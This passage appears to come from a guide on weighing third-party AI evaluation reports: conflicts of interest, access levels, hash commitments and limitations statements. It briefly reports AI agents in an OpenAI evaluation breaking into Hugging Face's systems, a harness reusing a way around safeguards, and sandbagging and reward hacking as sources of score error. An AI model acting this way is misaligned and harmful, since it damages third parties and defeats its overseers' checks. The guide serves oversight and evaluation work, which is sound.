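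The planned set of 50 problems was also not fully "unseen", because OpenAI would receive the problem statements, though not the solutions. OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve them, so the safeguard depended partly on its choosing not to. For the other problems, Epoch's staff cited a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them. Critics pointed out that a developer can also raise its score without training on the problems, by using the test repeatedly to choose between versions of a model.

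Fifty problems can expose a large inflation but not a small one. Suppose a model's true success rate is 25% on both the 50 held-out problems and the 250 others, and that the two groups are equally hard. The standard error of the difference between its two scores is:

√(0.25 × 0.75/50 + 0.25 × 0.75/250) ≈ 0.067

The gap would have to exceed about 13 percentage points to be statistically significant. If a model scored 25% on the known problems, a score of 10% on the others would look suspicious, but 18% would not.

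None of this is evidence that OpenAI cheated. Epoch's lead mathematician said he personally believed the score was legitimate, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had finished its own test. The harm was that readers who believed the problems were private had no reason to ask for that test.

#### The apology and the new rules

Epoch AI's staff called the lack of transparency a mistake and said they should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable part of the contract. Epoch then promised to give all contributors access to information about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose sponsorship and data access publicly without waiting to be asked.

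The promises applied to new work immediately, because OpenAI had already commissioned a harder set of problems. Readers can check whether the first announcement of any later FrontierMath release names the sponsor and owner, and says who has the problem statements and who has the solutions. These details should be there from the start, since adding them months later would repeat the original mistake. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether contributors knew them in time, and the best way to find out is to ask several contributors.

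The new rules cover disclosure but not ownership. Epoch could keep both promises and still sell a test to a company whose models it will later score. Readers would at least know about the arrangement and could give more weight to results on problems the company had never seen.

### What to ask an evaluation organisation

The FrontierMath case shows why partial answers are a problem. The statements "OpenAI supported the benchmark" and "Epoch can publish results for any model" were both true, but readers couldn't tell from either one who had the solutions.

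| Question | What a useful answer includes | An answer that leaves too much out |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | Money, computing credits and free model access, both for this project and for the organisation | A company "supported" the work |
| Who owns the tasks and results? | The owner, and whose permission others need to see them | The funder's name alone |
| Who saw the tasks and answers? | Separate lists for statements and solutions, with dates | The set is "held out" |
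| Who could review, change or delay publication? | The contract's wording, the changes requested and the changes made | The organisation "kept editorial control" |
| What ties do staff, directors and donors have to AI companies? | Recent jobs, shares, consulting, close relatives and current job offers | Nobody on the team works for the company |
| What did the organisation withhold, and who decided? | A list of omissions, with the reason for each and its effect on the conclusions | Some details are "sensitive" |

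Evaluators need to answer the question about review precisely, because some review is useful. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies get a structured chance to correct factual errors, without undue influence on the conclusions. Correcting errors can be hard to separate from influencing conclusions. A company might call the statement "the model attempted to deceive its users" inaccurate when it actually disagrees with how the evaluator interpreted a transcript. The evaluator can help readers judge by publishing the dates when it sent the draft and the company replied, along with any conclusion that changed in between.

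#### Money and access create different pressures

METR, Epoch AI and Apollo Research have all worked with OpenAI, but their documented ties differ. Epoch sold OpenAI a product. METR and Apollo tested OpenAI's models before release, and OpenAI reviewed their reports. An organisation in Epoch's position could lose a customer by publishing an unwelcome result, while one in METR's or Apollo's could lose its early access to models.

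An evaluator that takes no money from developers may still need their permission to test the next model, and its staff may hope to work for them one day. A reader comparing organisations' conflict-of-interest policies should therefore check that each covers access and future employment as well as money.

Access can also be too brief or too narrow to support independent work, and credit on a report is weak evidence of independence if the people credited cannot check the results again. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) asks who controls the computing power, data, funding and model access, how long the access lasts, and whether participants can publish separately and continue the work. It applies these questions to Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents. The Kenyan participants were credited as co-authors, but the public record does not show how long they had access or whether they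 could rerun the tests or reuse the material.

Funding evaluators differently could help. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that philanthropy has filled the gap so far but is unpredictable and too small. It proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, would help start. This would weaken the link between one company's payment and one evaluator's findings. But evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole, so it would matter a great deal who chose the recipients.

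### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of evaluation organisations. Its 2025 standard, AEF-1, sets "minimum operating conditions" for independent third-party evaluations. The standard's lead author, Conrad Stosz, chairs the Forum and is head of governance at Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the notice for the launch event, also lists him as a former acting director of the US government's CAISI. The co-authors include staff from METR and Epoch AI. The co-authors know the work well, but they also helped write the rules by which others will judge their own independence.

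AEF-1 requires evaluators to have enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are testing. It also recommends giving them relevant information such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), details of the training data, earlier internal test results and known weaknesses. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard does not specify when each kind of access is necessary. Two evaluators could therefore both claim "sufficient" access after very different tests.

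The conflict-of-interest rules have drawn sharper criticism. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard:

- checks current employment but misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers;
- requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they are testing, but does not expressly forbid control by one;
- is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues;
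- cannot deal with the hope of future access;
- allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

He illustrates the problem with an invented evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves to found an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity, and receives a job offer from the company during the evaluation.

Some of these gaps would be easy to close. Evaluators could require staff to report job offers and to leave the project if they want to consider one. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditing, in either direction. The hope of future access is harder to remove, because a company can stop inviting an evaluator without giving a reason. Bak-Coleman's example shows what weak rules could permit, but it is not evidence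 that any Forum member has softened a finding.

The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for some stricter conditions, at least for evaluators who work inside AI companies. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), its open letter with more than 100 signatories, states that leading AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant commercial business with them. Evaluators should refuse any payment or reward that depends on their findings, and keep full editorial control. They should also be open about their methods, their findings, the access they had and the wider terms of the work.

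By that test, an organisation that had recently sold a company a large set of test problems would probably not qualify as that company's embedded evaluator, even if it had disclosed the sale. But the letter allows fixed payments, which can still influence an evaluator who hopes for another contract.

How companies define independence now matters more. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA have pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge is voluntary, and the evaluators have no uniform set of rules. Readers told that an independent organisation has examined a company should therefore ask how the two defined "independent".

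### How much access the evaluator had

The same test result can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how much access the evaluator had to the model. If a model refuses to answer dangerous questions, an evaluator who can only send it prompts may be unable to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is following its safety training. An evaluator with access to a "helpful-only" version, without that training, can find out.

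Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to make such differences visible. Each level adds to the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and outputs, the model's written reasoning, a helpful-only version, and safety filters that the evaluator can switch off | Further training on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks words, and the probability of each word | Full view of the model's internal workings, and training towards goals the evaluator sets |
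| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, and details of the safeguards | Detailed methods of internal tests, and settings for tools and data access | Full internal reports and transcripts, detailed contents of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in ability | A very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the result |

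AL2 adds word probabilities, which an evaluator can use to estimate how often a model would give an answer without sampling it hundreds of times. It also adds further training, which can bring out an ability that ordinary prompts miss and so gives a better idea of what the model could do in the worst case. At AL3, the evaluator can also look for signs inside the model that it is deliberately underperforming.

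Giving evaluators more access has drawbacks. Word probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design, and a leaked list of ways around the safety filters would help attackers. A longer test also takes up the developer's staff and may delay a release, and the developer may have changed the model by the time the report is finished. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks, for example by keeping the model on their own servers and recording everything the evaluator does. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for the leading companies.

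The researchers think the levels correspond to three standards for "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They acknowledge that others may read the code differently.

AL1, the lowest level, is meant to be the minimum, but it is more demanding than its name may suggest, and some prominent evaluations have fallen short of it. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, instead of the 20 business days AL1 requires. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests, but they usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. A finding of "no dangerous ability" after such a short test mainly rules out abilities that are easy to find.

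A single access level can also hide a weakness in one aspect of an evaluator's access. For example, the evaluator might get AL2 access to the model but only five days to use it. Reports should therefore describe the model access, the information provided and the time allowed separately.

### How much of the conclusion rests on the company's word

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, whereas access levels describe what an evaluator received. The AALs differ mainly in how much the auditors take on trust.

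At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which represents the best of current practice, as a starting point for all leading AI developers, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company's risks.

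At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically and organisationally feasible yet. For now, a determined company may have misled its auditors even in a good audit, and no one should suggest otherwise in a report.

The same work can score very differently on the two scales. An evaluator with complete access to one model has AL3 model access. But if the company chose that model, and nobody checked whether the company runs a more capable one internally, the evaluator can offer little assurance about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use of AI, information security and how companies make safety decisions, because even an unreleased model can cause harm.

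They also want reports to state the conditions under which each finding remains valid. A company can change a model, its software or its filters within days of an audit. If a report limits its conclusion to one model version with certain filters switched on, readers can tell when the conclusion no longer applies.

The proposal has many authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research, Epoch AI and AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. Some of their employers could gain work or influence if auditing became normal. The paper lists these affiliations and states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. Much of the argument for more auditing comes from people who might do it, though readers can still judge the levels on their merits.

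### Verifying evidence that nobody can publish

An organisation can let someone check its evidence even if it cannot publish it. Each method below addresses a different weakness, and an important claim may need several.

#### A reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement

The organisation or the developer can show the full evidence to an outside reviewer, who then publishes a judgement on whether it supports the claim. This kind of audit can catch selective reporting.

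The value of an evaluator's judgement depends on its agreement with the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that contracts cover access rights, information handling, conflicts of interest and legal protection for the evaluator. A developer may reasonably forbid copies outside its offices and set rules for storing or deleting notes. But if the developer controls the evaluator's notes and records too tightly, the review loses credibility. One compromise is to place the notes with a third party, known as escrow, so that the developer can't spread or destroy them. The paper also suggests rotating evaluators, since people who work with the same company for years may become less critical.

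The reviewer should choose which records to read. If the company picks 20 transcripts from 1,000, the reviewer can confirm only that those 20 exist and match the company's description of them. The published judgement should list what the reviewer asked for, what they received and what the company refused to provide.

A company's own assurance is a weaker substitute. Charnock and colleagues report that when METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own internal results. METR could not confirm this from the statement alone. A specific statement is still useful, because the company knows that a leaked document or a later investigation could prove it false.

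#### A held-out set that someone else runs

A separate organisation can hold back a set of problems and run the test itself. This protects against a developer that has trained on the known problems and an evaluator that reports only its favourite runs. It works best if the developer neither owns the set nor has seen the problem statements.

Even then, evaluators usually have to send the questions to the developer's servers, because the model runs there. METR's rule that providers must keep no data reduces the risk of a leak. A secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer that keeps its contents hidden from the machine's owner, could protect both sides better. Charnock and colleagues caution that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, and that such privacy tools need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for large tests.

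A held-out set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a developer tests ten versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score, part of that score is luck, even though nobody has seen the answers. The organisation that runs the set should therefore publish how many times each developer has used it.

#### A hash published in advance

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 64-character code for a file of any size. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code.

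Suppose an evaluator publishes the hash of its private tasks and marking rules in March, runs the test in June and shows the file to a reviewer in October. If the reviewer recalculates the hash and it matches, the file has not changed since March, so the evaluator did not replace hard tasks or change the marking rules after seeing the results.

A hash does not show that the tasks are sound, that the evaluator used them in the test, or that nobody else had a copy. If Epoch had published a hash of the FrontierMath problems in November 2024, the problems would have matched it, but readers still would not have known that OpenAI had the solutions.

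An evaluator could also misuse the method by publishing hashes of five sets of marking rules and later revealing only the set that gave the best result. To prevent this, evaluators should publish a numbered list of all their hashes, with a plain description of each, and account for every one afterwards.

Short answers need extra protection. If the answer to a problem is a whole number below a million, anyone can calculate the hash of every possible answer and see which one matches. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a long random string, called a salt, to the answer before calculating the hash, and keeping the string secret until it reveals the answer.

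Calculating a separate hash for each task also helps, because the evaluator can then reveal a few tasks without exposing the rest. The reviewer should choose which ones at random. If 20 out of 100 tasks are faulty, a random sample of ten has slightly less than a one-in-ten chance of including none of them. If the evaluator chooses the sample, the reviewer learns very little about the other tasks.

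#### A redacted report with a list of redactions

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a summary or a redacted report, and give the full version to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. The public version is much more useful if it shows where the gaps are. For each one, the list should give:

- the subject and approximate length of the missing passage;
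- the reason, such as a security risk, a trade secret or personal data;
- who asked for the redaction and who approved it;
- whether any conclusion depends on the missing material.

The last item matters most. Removing a paragraph about failed tests could reverse a report's conclusion, whereas removing an appendix of computer code may make no difference. Someone who did not make the redactions should read both versions and confirm that the public one gives a fair impression, because those who did are poorly placed to judge that.

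### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

Some claims are about a single event, so there is no test to repeat. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR published an independent investigation on 26 August, the same day as reports by OpenAI and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI.

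Outsiders can still check parts of the story. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, so outsiders don't have to rely on OpenAI's word that the attack happened. Hugging Face could also compare its own records with the reports' account of what reached its systems.

The agents' earlier actions and reasoning are much harder to check, because the agents were running in OpenAI's evaluation. The most important details in any such investigation are which records the investigators received, who selected them, and whether the investigators could search the original logs themselves. Investigators can accurately describe an extract supplied by a company and still miss something the company left out. The reports by METR and Redwood can corroborate each other's reading of the evidence, but if both relied on the same records,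 their agreement cannot show that the records were complete.

Some of METR's findings are also easier for another investigator to confirm than others. METR counted how many agents took part, and someone with the same logs and the same definition of "taking part" could repeat the count. METR also described what seemed to be the agents' main motive, but two careful people could read the same records and disagree about that. Anyone who quotes the description of the motive should keep METR's hedge and should not treat it as being as well supported as the count.

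Investigations like this would be easier to trust if their terms were set before an incident. The AI Evaluator Forum wants embedded evaluators to examine significant incidents of real-world harm as well as the models. An evaluator who already had access to the logs would depend less on what the company chose to hand over afterwards.

### When withholding is justified

Some details are dangerous to publish. A full transcript of a biology test could contain useful information about a pathogen, and a report on safety filters could explain how to get around them. Charnock and colleagues add that a transcript may reveal the software setup that drew out a harmful ability, which others could copy. Publication can't be undone, so an evaluator who is unsure has good reason to wait.

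When an evaluator withholds details, outsiders cannot tell whether those details were dangerous or just embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether someone softened or withheld negative findings. Secrecy can also make a result look more alarming than it is. For example, an evaluator might report that a model gave "significant help" with a dangerous task but withhold the transcript, which would show that any textbook offers the same help.

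*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends maximum transparency as the default. Evaluators should share enough for others to judge the quality and limits of the evaluation and, where feasible, to replicate it. Under that default, evaluators have to justify each omission, and a general appeal to security is not enough.

Much of the important information about an evaluation is safe to publish, even in a dangerous field. An evaluator can nearly always publish the number of tasks, how it chose them, the model version, the success rate, the margin of error and the number of attempts it excluded. It can also describe the human comparison group without revealing what those people had to make or do. If a report on a biological or cyber risk omits these basic figures, the danger of publishing them is unlikely to be the reason.

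When details do have to stay secret, someone other than the evaluator and the developer should read them and say publicly whether they support the claim. Until then, readers should treat the claim, whether alarming or reassuring, as the organisation's own judgement and give it no more weight than the organisation's record on checkable claims justifies.

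## Writing and judging a limitations statement

An evaluation organisation usually knows more than outsiders do about what could be wrong with its results, and it can use the limitations statement to share what it knows. Readers need to know which published number might be wrong, and by how much. Caveats that would be true of almost any evaluation are of little use to them.

### What makes a limitation useful

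A useful entry covers six things:

- the threat, or what could have gone wrong;
- the claim it affects;
- the direction of the error (too high or too low);
- its likely size;
- what the evaluators did about it, or why they did nothing;
- a conclusion that readers should not draw.

Suppose a model correctly answers 60 of 100 questions about dangerous biology and refuses to answer another 12. A generic caveat would be "Safety training may have affected the results." A useful entry would be:

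> The model refused 12 of the 100 questions, and the evaluators marked those answers wrong. The score of 60% may therefore understate what the model knows by up to 12 percentage points. Rewording the questions did not stop the refusals, and the developer did not provide a version without safety training. The model might do better for someone who got around that training.

The evaluators in this example don't know what the model would have answered, but they can count the refusals and work out the worst case. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators asks for that count. When there is nothing to count, evaluators can redo the analysis with another defensible choice or check a sample by hand. If they still can't estimate how much the limitation affects the result, they should say so and explain what it would take to find out.

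The direction of an error in a score is often easier to give than its size. According to OpenAI's playbook, reward hacking and contamination inflate scores, while refusals and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) lower them. Broken tasks can lower scores by rejecting correct answers or inflate them by giving the solution away.

Whether something is a limitation depends on the claim. As the ARC-AGI-3 scores showed, a standard harness suits comparisons between models but can understate what one model can do. Evaluators who try only simple prompts can report that a model's safeguards resist simple prompts, but not that they would resist an expert. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, it built a custom harness that reused a successful way around the safeguards on later requests. OpenAI said the method worked across the malicious cyber requests it had supplied.

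Evaluators should give the size in units that matter for the decision. For example, if each attempt costs $10 and independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker can expect to spend about $200 per success, which the low success rate alone doesn't show. OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider reporting this expected cost where they can measure success over repeated attempts.

A limitations statement should also quantify sampling error. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. The interval lets readers see that a second model's score of 87 is weak evidence that it is better, which they couldn't judge from "the sample was small" alone.

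### Reading someone else's statement

As a quick test, a caveat is generic if readers can't tell from the report which published number would change, and in which direction, if the caveat turned out to matter.

It also helps to sort the listed errors by whether they would make the headline result too high or too low. If they would all make it too low, the reader should ask what could have made it too high. Most evaluations have errors in both directions, as METR's human times do.

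A limitations statement may leave out the most serious limitation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) describes several common omissions in reports on dangerous capabilities. Some developers publish results only for models with safeguards switched on, which understates how dangerous the models would be if someone got around the safeguards. Some claim that a model scores "above human average" without saying which humans they mean. Others alter a public benchmark without clearly explaining the changes. For example, OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a biology test, into open-ended ones for its report on o3. This may well have improved the test, but readers need the details to compare the new scores with the old ones.

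McCaslin and colleagues also ask that a report state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether the evaluators decided this before the test. It should mention how long the team had to interpret the results before the model's release, and any notable disagreements about them. A team with two days to study its results has less basis for reassurance than one with a month.

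### What the reporting standards ask for

Several groups have published lists of what an evaluation report should contain, which outsiders can use to find what a report leaves out. A group that includes METR staff wrote the STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests, consulting 23 experts. Two other standards have similar names. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary sheet for each general-purpose model. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents an online tool that combines existing records about models, benchmarks and test runs.

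*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) offers a checklist called VERSIO-AI for academic papers that test language models. NIST AI 800-2, a US government draft, covers automated benchmarks, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's aims. ISED's guidance and OpenAI's playbook are shorter and less formal.

| Standard | Scope | Main items | Intended users | Evidence of use |
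|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Chemical and biological benchmark tests | Threat, test design and marking, elicitation, results, human or other comparison, interpretation | People who write reports and outsiders who grade them | Template and scoring rubric; the graded report on the paper's first page is a made-up example |
| EvalCards, by Dhar and colleagues | General-purpose models | Input types, languages, scores with metric and prompting method, safety tests, outside risk assessments | Developers, and readers with varied expertise | Trial cards for three models |
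| Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues | Published AI evaluation results | Items for five stages, from design to publication; none is compulsory | Researchers and policy readers | Applied to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks |
| VERSIO-AI v1.2, by Gringras and Salahshoor | Papers that test named language models on applied tasks | 13 items, centred on the model version and its setup | Authors, editors, reviewers and funders | Candidate version put out for comment; six published papers named as good examples |
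| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | Practices for setting objectives, running tests, and analysing and reporting results | Technical staff at evaluators, developers and deployers | Draft; the International Network built its own guide on it |
| ISED's guidance | All evaluations | Purpose, method, model settings, uncertainty and limitations, conflicts of interest | All evaluators | None reported |
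| OpenAI's playbook | Outside tests of capabilities and safeguards | Claim, task content, system tested, budget, elicitation, validity checks | Outside evaluators and readers of their reports | OpenAI asks evaluators of its own models to follow parts of it |

STREAM is the most useful of these for testing a conclusion, because it calls for a statement of what would prove the conclusion wrong. But it covers only the quality of the reporting, so a poor test that is well reported can get a good grade. OpenAI's playbook comes closest to requesting the direction and size of a limitation's effect, since it recommends that evaluators explain how confirmed cases of cheating, refusal or contamination affected the score. OpenAI has an interest here, as the playbook also promotes the company's Codex software as a harness. The playbook leaves open how to evaluate what models tend to do, as opposed to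 what they can do.

NIST does not appear to have finalised AI 800-2. It released the first public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, and the International Network's July guide still linked to that draft. Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that accuracy alone was not enough and asked it to make reliability a main objective of evaluations. NIST released a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), in November, with comments due by 22 February. "SI" appears to stand for "super intelligence", and uplift studies measure how much access to AI improves people's performance on a task.

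The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is only partly useful for writing a limitations statement. It tells evaluators to discuss how well a benchmark measures what they intend to measure, but it does not cover how to interpret the results. It also does not cover evaluations of agents, such as METR's, and refers readers to other documents, including NIST's draft and a METR protocol.

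### How real reports score

Reuel and colleagues checked about 102,000 published results against their own standard (the totals in the paper's abstract and main text differ slightly). For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the standard calls for. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside parties' records contained 16.6% of the fields the researchers looked for, and the developers' contained 0.0%.

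Readers can rarely make up for these gaps by comparing sources. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

The figures for missing details probably overstate the problem. The tool draws on a community database and on benchmark descriptions written by a language model, so it can miss a setting that appears only in an appendix. The researchers also chose the fields, and a report could lack many of them without misleading anyone. Even so, missing settings matter when two organisations' scores differ, because readers can't tell whether the setup explains the difference.

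Smaller checks found similar gaps. When Dhar and colleagues filled in a card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small general-purpose model, they found no metric for six of its 11 capability scores, no safety test and no outside risk assessment. In the audit behind VERSIO-AI, only 18.4% of full papers gave the date of the test. Gringras and Salahshoor also note that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 over its past two releases.

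Counting completed fields can't establish whether a limitation is informative. For that, someone has to read the entries.

### Grading METR's note on time horizons

Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, wrote METR's January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons. Nine months after the paper, he still saw people overstating how precise the measurements were and drawing conclusions that he thought the evidence did not fully support. The table grades the note's 11 entries against the six criteria. "Response" means what METR did about the problem, or its reason for doing nothing. The grades are judgements, and another reader might change some of those marked "partly".

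| Entry | Threat | Claim | Direction | Size | Response | Conclusion to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A horizon is not how long AI works alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not needed | Yes |
| Horizons are imprecise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Horizons differ between domains | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| The method does not suit every set of tasks | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
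| METR's choice of tasks may be biased | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| The tasks differ from real work | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Human times depend on conventions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| A horizon is not a limit for safe delegation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| 20% and 80% horizons are not independent | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
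| The data cannot support 99% horizons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Horizons of months or years are hard to interpret | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |

The entry on precision meets all six criteria. It gives a confidence interval, explains why intervals are wider for recent models, and warns readers against a specific comparison. The entry on domains is nearly as good. It reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models process visual input poorly.

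The two entries on METR's tasks are much weaker, although they matter most to anyone who wants to know what AI can do at work. Kwa explains that developers train their models on tasks that a computer can mark. METR's tasks are of that kind, so they will tend to overestimate real-world performance unless METR makes them more realistic than the developers' training tasks. He doesn't estimate the size of this effect. The entry on differences from real work mostly lists contrasts, such as "well-defined vs poorly defined", and leaves readers to work out how they affect the result.

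Sometimes nobody knows the explanation. OpenAI found that the price of freelance software tasks did not predict whether a model would succeed, although price should be a reasonable guide to the hours an engineer needs. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why. Admitting this is better than guessing, but he could have added that human working time may be a poor measure of difficulty for some software tasks.

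The entry on very long horizons includes an example of a forecast that builds on METR's data. Changing a single parameter in the AI Futures timelines model moves the predicted arrival of the first "Automated Coder" AI from 2028 to 2050. The forecast therefore depends heavily on an assumption for which there is little evidence.

Kwa also tells readers which conclusions he still stands by despite the caveats. These conclusions include a long-run doubling time of six to seven months and a forecast, made by extending that trend, that AI will reach a one-month horizon in 2030.

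His defence of the trend would be clearer with more numbers. He argues that it does not matter whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, because the slope would be "pretty similar". That sixfold range is about two and a half of the 11 to 14 doublings between GPT-2 and o3, so on a rough calculation the choice could change the doubling time by about a fifth. Including that figure would let readers decide whether the difference matters.

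#### Two entries in full

A full entry need not be long. On failed human attempts, the note gives the direction of the error but not its size. An expanded version could read:

METR averaged only the human attempts that succeeded, partly because using the failed ones would take many more attempts. Leaving out the failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, so the published horizons are too short. About half of the attempts at the longer tasks failed, and counting them could roughly double the human times. The true effect is probably smaller, because many people stopped for reasons unrelated to the task. Still, a two-hour horizon doesn't prove that an agent usually fails at work that takes a person three hours.

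The "roughly double" comes from a simple model, which assumes that people finish at a steady rate however long they have been working, and that failed attempts lasted as long on average as successful ones. With 286 successes in 558 attempts, the expected time to finish is 558/286, or about 1.95, times the average successful time. METR should be able to give a better figure using the actual length of each failed attempt. The participants' lack of context has the opposite effect and would need a separate entry.

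The entry on real work needs more rewriting:

> Most tasks in the suite are tidier than real work, and AI models do worse on messy tasks. A horizon therefore overstates the length of ordinary work that a model can do. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon may complete fewer than half of a company's two-hour software jobs. No model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks. METR found that performance improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks, so this problem affects the trend less than the horizons.

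Kwa could have written both entries in January, because the figures were already in the paper.

### Objections to disclosure standards

Some people worry that checklists invite box-ticking, and ISED warns that rigid templates can encourage gaming. Reuel and colleagues, who support better reporting, write that checklists take a lot of mental effort, duplicate work between teams and have not been widely adopted in the past. They respond by filling in as much as possible from existing records and making every field optional. This reduces the work, but it also lets an organisation leave the awkward fields empty.

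Asking for direction and size is a better way to prevent box-ticking. Anyone can write "task quality may affect results" without thinking about it, but a statement that the score may be up to 12 points too low is a claim that someone can check. Dhar and colleagues would add a clear procedure for challenging a report, with a form, a named team and published deadlines, and would require corrections when a challenge succeeds. This would give organisations a reason to take care over what they write.

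A second worry is that nobody reads long caveats. METR's experience supports this, since the original paper discussed its limitations at length and Kwa still had to correct misreadings nine months later. Organisations can put the one or two limitations that could change the conclusion directly beside the headline number, and the rest in an appendix. They can also write for different readers, as the Evaluation Cards tool does with separate views for research and policy readers.

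Others object that full disclosure helps developers train on the test or spreads dangerous information, and they are right about the test material itself. ISED points out that developers can use published questions to generate similar training data, so evaluators must withhold a large share of a test set to reduce the risk substantially. It recommends describing how the evaluators built and checked a sensitive dataset, perhaps with made-up examples, and sharing more detail only with trusted bodies. STREAM proposes that an independent third party read the sensitive details and publish a statement in the report.

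A limitations statement rarely needs that material. The biology example above reveals nothing about the questions. The main exception is a limitation that would help an attacker, such as a working method for getting around a model's safeguards. The evaluator can then state publicly that such a method exists and how often it worked, and give the details only to the developer.

Cost is a more serious obstacle. According to the International Network, outside evaluators often lack resources, and it is an open question whether cheaper versions of tests count as good practice. Kwa says that even METR did the least work it could to get a sufficiently robust result, because building tasks and timing people were so expensive.

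A known limitation takes minutes to write down but can take weeks to measure. Standards should therefore let a small organisation write "size unknown" if it narrows its claim to match. ISED wants the amount of disclosure to depend on the system's risk and potential impact, and Dhar and colleagues don't want reporting rules to force developers to run tests that need excessive computing power. McCaslin and colleagues add that a clear list can save time for a team on a tight deadline, and supply a three-page template.

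Cost also can't explain all the gaps in disclosure. In Reuel and colleagues' paired comparison, the developers disclosed less than the outside parties, even though developers usually have more money and already know their own settings.

### A minimum for a short report

A short report should include at least:

- the claim in one sentence, and the decision it should inform;
- the exact model version, harness, budget, active safeguards and test dates;
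- the number of tasks and runs, with a margin of error and what that margin covers;
- the human comparison group, or the reason for not having one;
- how many results involved cheating, refusals, contamination or broken tasks, and how the evaluators scored them;
- every known limitation that could change the conclusion, with its direction, its likely size, the evaluators' response and the conclusion to avoid;
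- the result that would have led to a different conclusion;
- who paid, who could review the report before publication, and what the evaluators withheld;
- where to report an error, and who will reply.

Most of these take a sentence or two, so the list should fit on two pages. If space is short, evaluators should drop minor limitations before they drop the direction or size of a major limitation's effect.

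## Keeping the paper, the blog post and the press statement consistent

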